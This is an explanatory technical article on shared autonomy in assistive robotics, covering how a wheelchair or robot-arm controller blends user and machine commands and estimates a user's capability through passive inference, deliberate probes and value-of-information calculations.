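# Information-gathering actions for estimating user capability in shared autonomy

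## What is shared autonomy, and why does the machine need to know what its user can do?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic controller jointly control one device, such as a powered wheelchair, a robot arm, a drone or a surgical tool. The person sends commands through a joystick, a set of head switches or a tube to sip and puff on. The controller computes its own commands from sensors and a planner, and the device's motion depends on both sets of commands. Engineers also call this shared control or assistive teleoperation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extends the term to teams in which a person and a robot move separately towards common goals.

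How much the controller should help depends on what the user can do alone, which no sensor measures directly. The controller can estimate this ability from ordinary use, and it can also test it deliberately, for instance by helping less for a few seconds and recording what happens. Researchers call such a test an information-gathering action, or a probe.

A woman steers a powered wheelchair with a joystick down a corridor towards a narrow doorway. The chair has range sensors and a controller that can plan a path through the door and take over the motors. Doorways are a fair test of driving. *A Participatory Approach to Develop the Power Mobility Screening Tool* recounts that therapists and equipment suppliers who reviewed a draft driving assessment added a 90° turn into a doorway, because it is essential to safe driving and comes up constantly. In *Adequacy of power wheelchair control interfaces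 for persons with severe disabilities*, a survey of 200 clinicians, respondents reported that 9 to 10 percent of trained patients find everyday use of the chair extremely difficult or impossible.

### The blending rule

Arbitration is the rule that decides how much of the motion comes from the person and how much from the controller. The simplest version is a weighted average:

applied motion = w × user command + (1 − w) × controller command

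Here w is the user's share, between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the woman drives alone, and at w = 0 she is a passenger. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes this rule as widely adopted for assistive wheelchairs. (Some authors attach the weight to the controller instead, so a high value in one paper can mean the same as a low value in another.)

Suppose the safe line runs straight ahead and her joystick points 20° to the left of it. With w = 0.9, the chair heads 18° left and hits the door frame. With w = 0.1, it heads 2° left and goes through. If she cannot hold a line, the high setting will leave her stuck at doorways. But if she is a good driver who swung left to make room for somebody coming out, the low setting will steer her back toward the line she chose to leave, and it will keep overriding her in this way for as long as she owns the chair.

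Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured this trade-off with 24 people who steered a robot arm by joystick. As the controller's share of control rose, the arm took shorter paths and participants had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing the movement. Path length and sense of agency correlated at 0.52. The participants came from a general university pool, and Collier and colleagues warn against assuming that the result applies directly to disabled users.

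A middle value can also fail because, as Trautman points out, the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If the driver means to pass a pillar on the left and the controller plans to pass it on the right, equal weights steer the chair toward the pillar.

Many systems set w by their confidence about the user's intent, meaning the goal she is trying to reach. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user's share stays at a baseline until the probability of the likeliest goal passes a threshold, then falls as confidence grows and the goal gets nearer. Reaching such a threshold can take a long time. When Javdani and colleagues had people spear food with a robot arm, a method of this kind assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and it first reached its threshold after 29.4 seconds. A deeper problem for the driver at the door is that confidence about where she is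 going doesn't show whether she can get there. If anything, a struggling driver gets less help than a good one, because her wavering commands point less clearly at the doorway.

### Four causes of one bad approach

Suppose the wheelchair drifts left and stops against the door frame. The user may lack skill because she is new to the chair, in which case practice will probably fix the problem and the controller should gradually reduce its help. She may have an impairment, such as a tremor or a weak grip, that prevents her from making the movement she intends, and she may then need steady help or a different interface. She may have had another goal, perhaps reaching the light switch beside the door, in which case the controller should let her steer. Or she may be unwilling to steer because she is tired or content to let the controller finish the job.

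Capability means what a user can do unaided with a given device and interface, whether skill or impairment sets the limit. It is separate from intent and willingness, though any of the three can explain the same scrape on the door frame.

That definition should include the interface. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) had 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people operate a robot arm through three interfaces. The smoothness of the arm's path depended strongly on both injury and interface, and one participant without upper-limb control could not use the joystick. Yet the two groups' commands were similar, except in how often people issued them with the joystick. The study was a small pilot, but it suggests that a controller cannot identify the cause of poor control from the user's commands alone.

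Robots are known to mistake a user's goal for an error. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a user who steers a robot arm towards a fridge door that is not on the robot's list of tasks. Existing systems treat this as a slip and pull the arm towards a task on the list, however often the user tries again. Robots can also confuse strategy with inability. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who always leaves the bulky object to the robot, which may be a plan or may be because they cannot lift it.

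Shared autonomy can fail even when the user is not at fault. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a computer search to find situations in which shared autonomy fails. They found that a robot arm could fail to reach the right object, even with a nearly perfect simulated user, if two objects stood in line in front of it.

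### How models represent capability

The simplest way to represent what a user can do is a list of yes/no abilities. Tisnikar and colleagues describe a partner by a string of ones and zeros, and if the partner attempts an action that needs an ability they lack, the action has no effect. For the wheelchair driver, the entries might be "can hold a straight line", "can reverse" and "can turn on the spot". Such a list is useful for deciding who should do what, but it can't represent a driver who gets through the door four times out of five.

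A continuous skill score can represent her. Nejati Javaremi and Argall mention a wheelchair skill profile based on how smoothly and directly the user drives. A later section covers how real wheelchairs use such scores.

Goal-inference systems mostly use a third device, the rationality parameter, written β. It says how reliably a person's commands serve their goal:

probability of a command ∝ exp(β × value of that command for the goal)

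At β = 0 commands are random, and as β grows the best command becomes nearly certain. Suppose the driver can steer left, straight or right, and that for reaching the doorway straight is worth 0 and the other two are worth −1 each. She then steers straight 33% of the time at β = 0, 58% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The name is unfortunate because a tremor lowers β just as confusion does. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) explicitly uses β as a measure of expertise. Its simulated users took 45% longer without shared autonomy than with it when β was 75, and 30% longer when β was 1,000, so shared autonomy helped the less skilled users more.

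A wrong β also distorts the controller's inference of goals, and guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. Suppose a side corridor opens to the left, the controller gives the doorway and the corridor even odds, and the joystick jerks left once. For a driver with β = 1, the probability of the corridor rises to 73%. If the controller assumes β = 5, the probability rises to over 99%, so it would treat a single tremor as a near-certain choice of the corridor. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood assigned to what they really want falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

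A low β can mean that the user has poor skill and needs more help, or that she wants a goal the robot hasn't listed and should have more control. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) estimates a separate β for every goal on the robot's list, based on how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal. If every estimate is low, the robot concludes that the user wants something not on the list and hands control back. The user's share of control, w, is 1/β, capped at 1, so an estimate of 4 gives w = 0.25 and an estimate of 0.5 gives w = 1. This rule suits an able user with a new goal, but it would withdraw help from a driver with a severe tremor who plainly wants to go through the door, just where she needs it.

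### Belief, updating and the POMDP

A system cannot directly observe what its user can do, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. After a new observation, Bayesian updating multiplies each probability by how likely that observation would be if the possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the controller starts with a probability of 0.6 that the woman can get through the doorway unaided and 0.4 that she cannot. An able driver clips the frame on 10% of attempts and a struggling one on 60%. She drives alone and clips it. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching clip rate gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.30, gives 0.2 and 0.8, so one scrape lowers the probability that she is able from 0.6 to 0.2. This result depends on which possibilities the controller includes. Here it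 leaves out the light switch as a goal, so it would count a deliberate turn towards the switch as evidence of inability. A fuller belief covers combinations of possibilities. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, keeps joint probabilities over goals and values of β.

To turn a belief into an action, researchers often use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions in sequence when part of the state is hidden. For the wheelchair, the state includes the chair's position, which the sensors measure, and the driver's capability and goal, which they do not. The actions are steering, slowing down, changing w and speaking a prompt. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. An observation rule gives the probability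 of each joystick movement for each kind of driver. A reward function assigns positive values to getting through and negative values to hitting the frame, wasting time and annoying the driver. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every possible belief.

In a full POMDP, an action can be worth taking for the information it reveals, because a better belief leads to better choices later. Exact solutions are usually impractical to compute, however, and an approximation can ignore the value of information. Javdani and colleagues, who treat the user's goal as the hidden state, use an approximation that scores each action as if all uncertainty would disappear immediately afterwards. Under that assumption, it is never worth choosing an otherwise worse action to gather information. They consider this an advantage because the system will not oppose the user to learn more.

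### Passive inference and probes

Passive inference means estimating something about the user from behaviour the system did nothing to provoke. A probe is an action the system takes at least partly to learn about the user. The Bayesian arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the system picks its actions differently.

Passive inference is slow when a person would act the same way under every possibility being considered. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, studied this problem in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, many of which begin with the same steps. Their robot steered people towards "critical decision points", states where different goals call for different next moves, while weighing the expected information against progress on the meal. It identified goals earlier and more accurately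 than the methods they compared it with. The robot was inferring goals, but the same idea applies to capability, since able and struggling drivers both go straight in the middle of a wide corridor but behave differently at a doorway.

The results of able and struggling drivers differ much only if the controller leaves enough of the steering to them. In the earlier example, the belief that the woman is able was 0.2. If the controller does most of the steering, a clean pass might have a probability of 98% for an able driver and 95% for a struggling one, so seeing one raises the belief only to 0.205. If she steers alone, the probabilities are 90% and 40%, and a clean pass raises the belief to 0.36. Letting her steer alone is therefore far more informative, but it also carries a 50% chance that she clips the frame (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5). The controller therefore has to weigh the value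 of information, which is the expected improvement in later decisions, against the risk of the test.

Besides reducing help in this way, a system can probe the user's ability by choosing the task, for example by suggesting a route through a doorway of medium width that a good driver can usually get through but a poor one usually can't. It can also move first, easing the chair slightly to the right and recording whether the driver corrects it and how quickly. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) traces this approach to work on driving, in which a robot planned its path to learn as much as possible about a person's driving style. The system can also ask the user to act, with a spoken request such as "please take the chair through this door yourself".

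## What can be learned by watching alone, and where does it mislead?

Passive inference is attractive because it adds no risk or delay. The woman in the wheelchair drives through doorways every day anyway, and a controller that only records how she does it never has to let her hit the frame to get a measurement. Under the right conditions, those records come fairly close to being enough to estimate her capability without probes.

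### Scoring each choice against a planner

Watching works best when a computer can calculate how good every available action is and nobody is helping the user. Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues set up such a case in *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*. People hired online did a simulated kitting job, fetching parts from stacked containers and arranging them on a tray, and tried to use as few actions as possible. At each step, a planner counted the actions that would remain after every possible move. Moves were optimal, redundant or mistaken, and mistaken moves left the most actions to do.

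The expertise score is β, the rationality parameter, and Bayes' rule updates it after every move. Suppose the best move leaves ten more actions, a redundant one eleven and a mistake twelve. A user with β = 2 then picks the best move 87% of the time and makes a mistake 1.6% of the time. For a user with β = 0.5, the figures are 51% and 19%. A good move is therefore only 1.7 times as likely from the better user, while a mistake is about 12 times as likely from the worse one. As a result, a couple of mistakes are enough to identify a novice, but establishing competence takes a long run of good moves. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found that experts did take longer to identify than novices.

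Twenty-eight people finished all seven tasks. After 25 actions, the score, β, correlated strongly (−0.7 or stronger) with the total number of actions a person used in almost every task. On four of the tasks, a moderate correlation appeared within the first 5 to 10 actions. On average, the method could distinguish novices from experts after a third of the novices' errors. With every action counted, the correlations ran from −0.93 to −1.0. These are less impressive than they look because each wasted move both lowers β and adds one to the total. The early correlations matter more because help has to come during the task, and many older methods score a person only once it is over.

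The method needed up to 30 actions to identify all the novices on an easy task, but about 20 on a hard one. A system that only watches cannot choose how hard the task is.

Errors in the planner also distort the score. If the planner's model of the task is out of date, good moves look like bad ones, and Carreno-Medrano and colleagues accept that a low β could result from this or from a user misunderstanding how the task works. Zurek and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the robot's list of goals is incomplete. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) adds another possible cause, a mismatch between the command a person meant to give and the one the interface measured. If a driver judges the doorway correctly but puffs when she meant to sip, her β falls as if she had misjudged it, although she needs a controller that filters out such slips.

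### Fitting β to one user

Most systems that infer goals never estimate β for the individual user. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, fitted a single value, 0.045, to pilot data and used it for every participant, even though they noted that it has to account for awkward interfaces, cognitive and physical impairments, obstacles and distractions.

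Jain's 2019 dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, fits β to each user instead. The larger β is, the more strongly a command pointing at an object counts as evidence that the object is the user's goal. To fit it, the user first steers a robot arm towards goals that the software knows. For each object on the table, the software compares the direction of the user's command, smoothed over two seconds, with the direction the controller would choose for that object.

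The software then searches for the β that minimizes the log-loss of its goal predictions. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the true goal. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. If β is too high, a shaky command that points at the wrong object produces a confident wrong prediction and a large loss. If β is too low, the software spreads probability across several goals even when the commands are clear.

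Jain tried this with 24 uninjured people and 6 people with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy, each using either a joystick or a sip-and-puff tube. Log-loss was significantly lower with a person's own β than with the values fitted to other participants. This is good evidence for passive inference, because it shows that people differ consistently enough for one training task to detect it. Assistance based on these predictions also shortened the tasks, but Jain ran no assisted trials with a shared β, so we can't tell whether the personal fit contributed to the time saved.

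The fitted β is the value that best predicts a user's goals, not a skill score, since a user can point clearly at a mug and still be unable to grasp it. Its size also depends on how the software scales its measure of agreement, so doubling every agreement score would halve β. (The kitting study considered values from 0.5 to 5, while Jain and Argall's pilot value was 0.045.) Joystick users had higher values than sip-and-puff users, but each person used only one interface, so the difference could come from the people rather than the interface. The calibration works because the software already knows the goal. In everyday driving it doesn't, so it again can't tell a poor driver from one who is going somewhere else.

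### Inferring what a partner cannot do

A single number also can't show which part of a job to hand over. The method that Tisnikar and colleagues call CE-CM, short for Capability Estimation via Contextual Models, estimates a list of yes/no abilities. After each task that a person and a robot complete together, the robot's software goes through these steps:

1. It draws 500 possible ability lists at random.
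2. For each list, a planner works out how the person and the robot would do the task together if that list were true.
3. It compares each simulated run with what actually happened and keeps the lists whose runs are close enough.
4. It pools the lists kept from all tasks so far and credits the person with an ability if more than half of them include it.
5. It plans the next task on that basis, and the robot carries out only its own part of the plan.

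If a person can't put things down in the bedroom, lists that include that ability will tend to produce simulated runs in which she carries the blanket there. She didn't, so those lists are rejected. The simulations replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which would be too hard to calculate here.

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people tidying a flat with a robot. The method estimated which of 20 abilities each partner had, such as picking things up in the study or washing things in the kitchen. One type of partner could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room. The other could move around freely but handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. By the end of each five-task run, the estimates were almost entirely correct. The share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to under 30% for the more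 able partner and under 5% for the less able one. Some of the remaining corrections concerned only the order of the work. The less able partner also left fewer workable plans to choose from, which probably made them easier to predict.

This is about as good as passive inference gets, and it needs no training on earlier users. It can also track changes in a user's abilities. In a second test, a cooking game, a simulated partner switched to a different set of limits after five tasks. The estimate moved to the new set with an error of about 0.1, meaning it got about one ability in ten wrong.

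Still, collecting this data takes effort from the user. The method assumes that the observed run follows the person's plan, which holds because the person overrides the robot whenever it does something else. At the start of the household test, the person had to override roughly three actions in four. A simulated person doesn't tire of this, but someone working a robot arm through a sip-and-puff tube would find it exhausting and might reasonably stop correcting the robot. The observed run would then no longer show that person's plan.

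Watching a user also provides no evidence about abilities that the tasks never require. The list of 20 abilities included washing things in the living room, bedroom, bathroom and study, where the simulated flat allowed no washing. The software could not learn about those abilities from the user's behaviour, so it had only its starting assumption that any given ability had an 80% chance of being present. That assumption happened to be right for the more able partner.

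### The same test with real people

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people each playing 15 rounds of the cooking game Overcooked with a computer assistant, for a total of 225 runs. The game has ten abilities, and it blocked some of them depending on which of three restrictions applied. Many different plans work about equally well in this game, and people rarely followed the one the planner produced. CE-CM often found no samples close enough to keep, and it typically accepted fewer than 10 per task.

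A second version, CE-CM-Div, simulates up to 50 different plans for each ability list and keeps the list if any plan resembles what the person did. After five tasks, it had kept between 120 and 175 sampled lists. The table compares the share of the ten abilities that each version got wrong with the share a robot would get wrong by assuming that everyone can do everything.

| What the player could not do | CE-CM (one plan per list) | CE-CM-Div (many plans per list) | Assuming full ability |
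|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

(The range in the second row depends on whether "cannot cut" rules out chopping, the two knives or all three.)

Guessing each ability by a coin flip would give an error of 0.5. With one plan per list, the method did about that well on two restrictions and much worse on the third. Simulating 50 plans per list was a large improvement and clearly better than guessing, but barely better than assuming full ability without watching at all. This may be because a list was accepted if any one of its 50 plans fit, which makes it easier for wrong lists to be accepted as well as right ones.

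The error rate gives equal weight to overestimating and underestimating a person's abilities. A robot that overestimates them leaves the person jobs they can't do, while one that underestimates them takes over jobs the person could have done. A robot that assumes full ability can only overestimate. The published error rates don't show how many of CE-CM-Div's mistakes are of each kind, and for an assistive device that would matter more than the total.

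Watching could do better or worse than this. The software drew the tasks at random, so some may have revealed little about the players' restrictions. The players could read their restrictions on the screen, but a person who has recently lost strength in one hand has no such list. She may try things and fail, and a failed attempt is much better evidence of inability than no attempt. She may also avoid things she could do.

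### Several strategies fit one set of abilities

Knowing a person's capabilities isn't enough to predict which actions they will choose. Before the human study, Tisnikar and colleagues ran the cooking game with simulated partners, and the error after five tasks was between 0.18 and 0.20. The robot assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions. Yet for two of the three restrictions, the partner kept correcting it about as often as before, because several plans were equally good and the robot kept choosing a different one from its partner. Human players also differed in their choices under identical restrictions. Their approaches varied widely on some of the three-ingredient recipes, although they all settled on the same approach for one combination of layout and recipe.

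The same ambiguity also arises when inferring ability from behaviour, and there it is worse. Suppose the wheelchair driver always takes the long way round to the kitchen and never uses the narrow door. She may be unable to get through it, or she may like the view on the longer route. If she would take the long route every time in either case, each trip is equally probable under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay the same however many trips are observed. More data averages out noise, but it can't resolve this ambiguity. Separating inability from choice requires some kind of experiment.

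### People steer differently when they are helped

Passive methods also tend to assume that people give the same commands with help as without it. Jain's calibration, for example, fits β to a user on the training task and then uses it to guide the assistance. Aronson and Short (2024) call this the stationarity assumption and test it twice in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*.

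In the first study, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into drifting bubbles. Each played three one-minute rounds: one alone, one in which the ball's motion was an equal mix of their command and the controller's, and one in which the controller did all the steering and used the key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted. Players popped more bubbles with more help, but they also played differently. With equal control, ten people described steering in a general direction and leaving the fine aim to the controller, compared with three when they steered alone. With the controller in charge, ten described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight said they did very little. The recorded key presses were consistent with these descriptions, as players changed direction less with each increase in help.

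If somebody steers carefully in one round and mashes the keys in the next, their expertise score β would fall from a respectable value to near zero within minutes, with no change in ability. The round with equal control is more worrying for a designer, because the user's commands are coarse but still look purposeful, and a controller could easily infer that the user can't steer finely. Some of this behavior resembles slacking, the tendency to reduce effort when a robot will do the work, but aiming at a cluster of bubbles and letting the controller finish is also a good way to play.

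The second study took place in a public walkway, where 30 people used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance was designed to pull the arm towards points with no cup. A person who steered as if the arm were unassisted would have missed, so a successful grasp meant steering against the pull. Everyone succeeded in at least one of eight attempts.

Good compensation of this kind looks like bad steering. Suppose the driver's and the wheelchair controller's inputs have equal weight, and the controller steers 20° to the right of the doorway. To go straight to the doorway, the driver has to steer 20° to the left of it. A controller that models her steering as unassisted would record a 20° error, or a wish to go left, even though she is handling the chair well.

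Success rates were just as misleading. In the first four attempts, with the person's and the system's inputs weighted equally, 16 of the 30 people made at most one successful grasp. Aronson and Short then raised those people's share of control to 0.8 and halved the arm's speed, and they succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The slower speed and practice must account for some of the improvement. Even so, a system that judged ability from the first four attempts would have given about half the participants low ratings, partly for errors that its own assistance caused.

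Some participants began by moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded. Software that treats every command as an attempt to reach something would have misinterpreted these movements.

Both tasks were simple and short, and most participants were students, so people may adapt less, or more slowly, to a complicated device. Many participants in the walkway had also watched others play before their turn. Neither study calculated a capability estimate, so the size of the resulting error is unknown. The studies do show that commands given under one level of help poorly predict commands under another, at least until someone models the change.

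### Help hides errors

Even if the driver gives exactly the commands she would give alone, the controller can misjudge her, because its own corrections affect the result. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes systems that give more help when a user takes too long or gives erratic commands, and less when she seems adept. This rule is sensible if the measure of performance reflects the user's own contribution. Completion time doesn't, because a heavily assisted wheelchair gets through a door quickly regardless of the driver's skill.

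In the earlier doorway example, the controller's belief that the woman is able stood at 0.2. An able driver had a 90% chance of a clean pass alone and 98% with heavy help, while a struggling driver had a 40% chance alone and 95% with heavy help. Suppose she now makes five clean passes with heavy help. If the controller scores them as though she had driven alone, its belief rises from 0.2 to 0.94, and it hands over the steering. If she is a struggling driver, she'll then hit the frame on six attempts out of ten. The controller will detect the scrapes, increase its help, record another run of clean passes and repeat the same error.

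Accounting for the help when scoring the five passes avoids this cycle. The belief then rises only to 0.23, which is accurate but almost useless. At that rate, it takes about 26 clean passes with heavy help to shift the belief as far as one clean pass without help.

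## When is it worth testing the user, given what a test costs?

Letting the driver steer alone gives the controller much better evidence of her ability, but she may hit the frame. Whether the test is worth that risk depends on how the result would change what the controller does.

### A trial at the doorway

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The doorway is narrower than the earlier one, so a struggling driver rarely gets through it alone. The controller starts with a probability of 0.6 that the woman can get through alone. At each doorway it either hands over the steering, which is worth +10 if she is able and −20 if she is not, or helps, which is worth +4 either way. Before the first doorway it can also run a supervised trial, in which she drives alone at low speed while a therapist stands ready to stop the chair. An able driver passes the trial 90% of the time and a struggling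 one 20%. The trial is worth −3, which accounts for her time and effort and the risk of a scrape.

Without the trial, handing over is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the controller helps and gets 4. Handing over becomes the better choice only when the belief that she is able rises above 0.8. With the trial, the calculation runs as follows:

1. She passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.
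2. A pass raises the belief to 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. The controller then hands over, which is worth about 6.13 per doorway.
3. A failure lowers the belief to 0.06 / 0.38, or about 0.16. The controller keeps helping, for 4 per doorway.
4. The average over both results is 0.62 × 6.13 + 0.38 × 4 = 5.32 per doorway.

The trial therefore adds 1.32 at each later doorway. Two doorways bring in 2.64, which is less than the trial costs, and three bring in 3.96, so it pays from the third later doorway on. A perfect test would give 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 per doorway, which means that no test of her ability could add more than 3.6. (The figure of 1.32 is a little low, because the controller would go on learning after it handed over. One failure would drop the belief from 0.87 to 0.46, and it would start helping again.)

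The general definition has the same form:

value of information = expected value of the best action after the observation − value of the best action without it

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove that this quantity is never negative, since a system can always ignore what it observes. That holds only on average, before subtracting the cost, and if the probabilities are right. A single trial can still mislead, since there is an 8% chance that the woman is a struggling driver who passes by luck. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) states that a source of information is worth obtaining only if its expected value exceeds its cost.

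### Learning a lot and changing nothing

Information gain instead measures how much an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by Shannon entropy, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for a yes/no question whose answer is yes with probability p. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the decision-based approach back to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments by how much they reduce expected loss, and credits Dennis Lindley with rating experiments by information gain.

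The two measures can rank the same test in opposite orders across drivers. The table shows the trial for three drivers about whom the controller starts with different beliefs.

| Starting belief that she is able | Choice without the trial | Information gain | Value per later doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Help | 0.33 bits | 0 |
| 0.6 | Help | 0.39 bits | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | Hand over | 0.16 bits | 1.38 |

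For the first driver, a pass raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.66. The controller has learned a good deal, but 0.66 is still below 0.8, so it helps her whatever happens and the trial is worth nothing. For the third driver the trial teaches half as much and is worth more than it is for either of the others, because a failure would make the controller take over. (It would hardly need a formal trial for her, though, since it is about to hand over anyway and can watch what happens.)

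A test that would not change any decision by itself can still be useful as the first of a series. If the first driver passes twice, the belief reaches 0.90 and the controller hands over. A plan that runs a second trial only after a pass costs 4.23 on average and adds 0.79 per doorway, so the gain exceeds the cost from the sixth doorway on. A controller that evaluates one trial at a time would miss this gain.

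A test's value also depends on how many decisions its result can inform. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that adding a separate decision problem makes information more valuable. If the trial also helps a therapist decide whether to fit a different joystick, it is worth more than its value at the doorway alone.

Robots often maximize information gain, mostly for computational reasons. Javdani (2017), in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, notes that choosing tests optimally by their value for decisions is intractable in general. Entropy reduction has diminishing returns, so simply taking the test that looks best at each step comes provably close to the best plan. However, he objects that this approach reduces uncertainty "indiscriminately".

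His alternative starts with a list of hypotheses and, for each decision, the set of hypotheses under which that decision would work. Testing stops as soon as a single decision would work under every remaining hypothesis. For example, a robot that has to press a microwave button can stop feeling for the microwave once a single push would hit the button wherever the microwave might still be. Javdani proves a similar guarantee for this approach, and in his experiments it outperformed methods that ignore the decision. The wheelchair's controller would only need to find out whether the driver's skill is above or below the threshold for handing over control, not exactly how skilled she is.

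### Costs, horizons and changing ability

If the trial costs 1, it is worthwhile even if the user will go through only one doorway afterwards. At a cost of 10, it takes eight doorways to justify the trial, and at 20 it takes sixteen. So it may not be worth testing a museum visitor who borrows a wheelchair for an hour, but it is probably worth testing somebody who will use the same wheelchair for years.

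*D-World* (2026), a robot-planning system, gives a rule for choosing between probing first and taking a risky action immediately. Probing first saves time if the action's chance of success is below 1 − (cost of probing / cost of failure). If a probe costs 3 and a failure costs 20, the threshold is 0.85. Our driver, at 0.6, is below that, so the rule would favor testing even for a single doorway. But the rule compares probing only with taking the risk, and the wheelchair can also help at a guaranteed cost of 4, which makes the test less urgent.

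Results also go out of date. A driver may improve with practice, tire during the afternoon or lose strength as a disease progresses. Suppose her ability has some chance at each doorway of being redrawn at random from the original 60/40 odds. After a pass, the belief slides from 0.87 back towards 0.6, and the controller stops handing over when it falls below 0.8. If the chance of a change is 2% per doorway, the pass stays useful for 15 doorways and the trial brings in 8.8 on average. At 5% it brings in 3.06, barely enough to justify the trial. At 10% it brings in 1.2, so the trial isn't worthwhile however long she keeps the chair. These figures leave out what the controller would learn from her driving after it handed over, which would keep the belief more up to date.

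The result of a failed trial also becomes outdated, and the system can't correct it by watching the user drive unaided, because it is now helping. If the user's ability has a 2% chance of changing at each doorway, the belief that the user is capable takes 61 doorways to rise from 0.16 to 0.47, the point where another single trial could change whether the system helps. A system that tests only once will keep helping some people who have since learned to drive.

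### Why a helpful controller can stay ignorant

If driving with help reveals nothing about ability, the controller in the example never revises its estimate. It starts at 0.6, where helping is the better choice, so it helps at every doorway and the estimate stays at 0.6. An able driver loses 6 points each time for as long as she owns the chair, and there may never be a collision or complaint to reveal the mistake. If the controller instead wrongly hands over the steering, the chair soon hits the door frame, and the controller can correct its estimate.

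In practice, helped driving reveals a little about ability. With the pass rates assumed earlier under heavy help, 98% for an able driver and 95% for a struggling one, an able driver would need about 80 helped doorways on average to raise the belief that she is able from 0.6 to 0.8. By then she would have lost about 480 points to avoid a trial that would have lost her 3.

Control engineers have known a version of this trap since the 1960s and call it the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a system whose response to each unit of input is uncertain. A cautious controller applies

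input = −(mean response × current error) / (mean response² + variance of the response)

in the simplest case, where input itself is free. Take an error of 1 and a mean response of 1. If the controller is sure of the response, it applies an input of −1. With a variance of 9 it applies −0.1, and with a variance of 99 it applies −0.01. Such a small input barely moves the system, so there is little to learn from what happens next. If the noise in the system has a variance of 1, the uncertainty about the response falls from 9 to 8.3, whereas an input of −1 would have brought it down to 0.9. The more uncertain the controller is, the less it does and the less it finds out.

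The cautious rule is correct if only one step remains. Klenske and Hennig show that a controller has to plan at least two steps ahead before probing can look worthwhile, just as the doorway trial is worthwhile only if more doorways follow. In their two-step example, the best first input is nonzero and can be positive or negative, because a push in either direction shows how the system responds. Most real systems can't be solved exactly in this way, so designers approximate, and some approximations remove the reason to probe.

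### Hindsight optimization

The approximation best known in shared autonomy is the one that Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied to inferring a user's goal. Hindsight optimization scores each action like this:

score of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × value of the action if the goal were known from then on)

A robot arm can use this rule to help before it knows what the user wants. If two cups stand ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with both, so the arm moves forward. If the hand is between the cups, no movement helps with both, so the arm waits until the user's commands favor one.

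The weakness is in the last few words of the formula. A method that assumes it will soon learn the user's capability anyway has no reason to test for it. Suppose the wheelchair controller used this method with ten doorways ahead. It would value each doorway at 7.6, the value under perfect information, whether or not it ran the trial, so the trial would seem only to lose 3 points. The controller would skip it and help at the first doorway, then make the same assumption at each doorway after that, and end up with 40 points. Running the trial would have given 53.2 − 3 = 50.2.

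Arora and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Some actions, including the supervised trial, are useful only for the information they provide. When the value of that information exceeds the action's penalty, hindsight optimization falls short of the best policy by at least the difference, which is 10.2 points for the trial. Their example is a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 100 points and opening the tiger's door earns 0. Listening subtracts 1 point and reveals where the tiger is. An agent that listens first gets 99 points, while hindsight optimization never listens and gets 50 on average.

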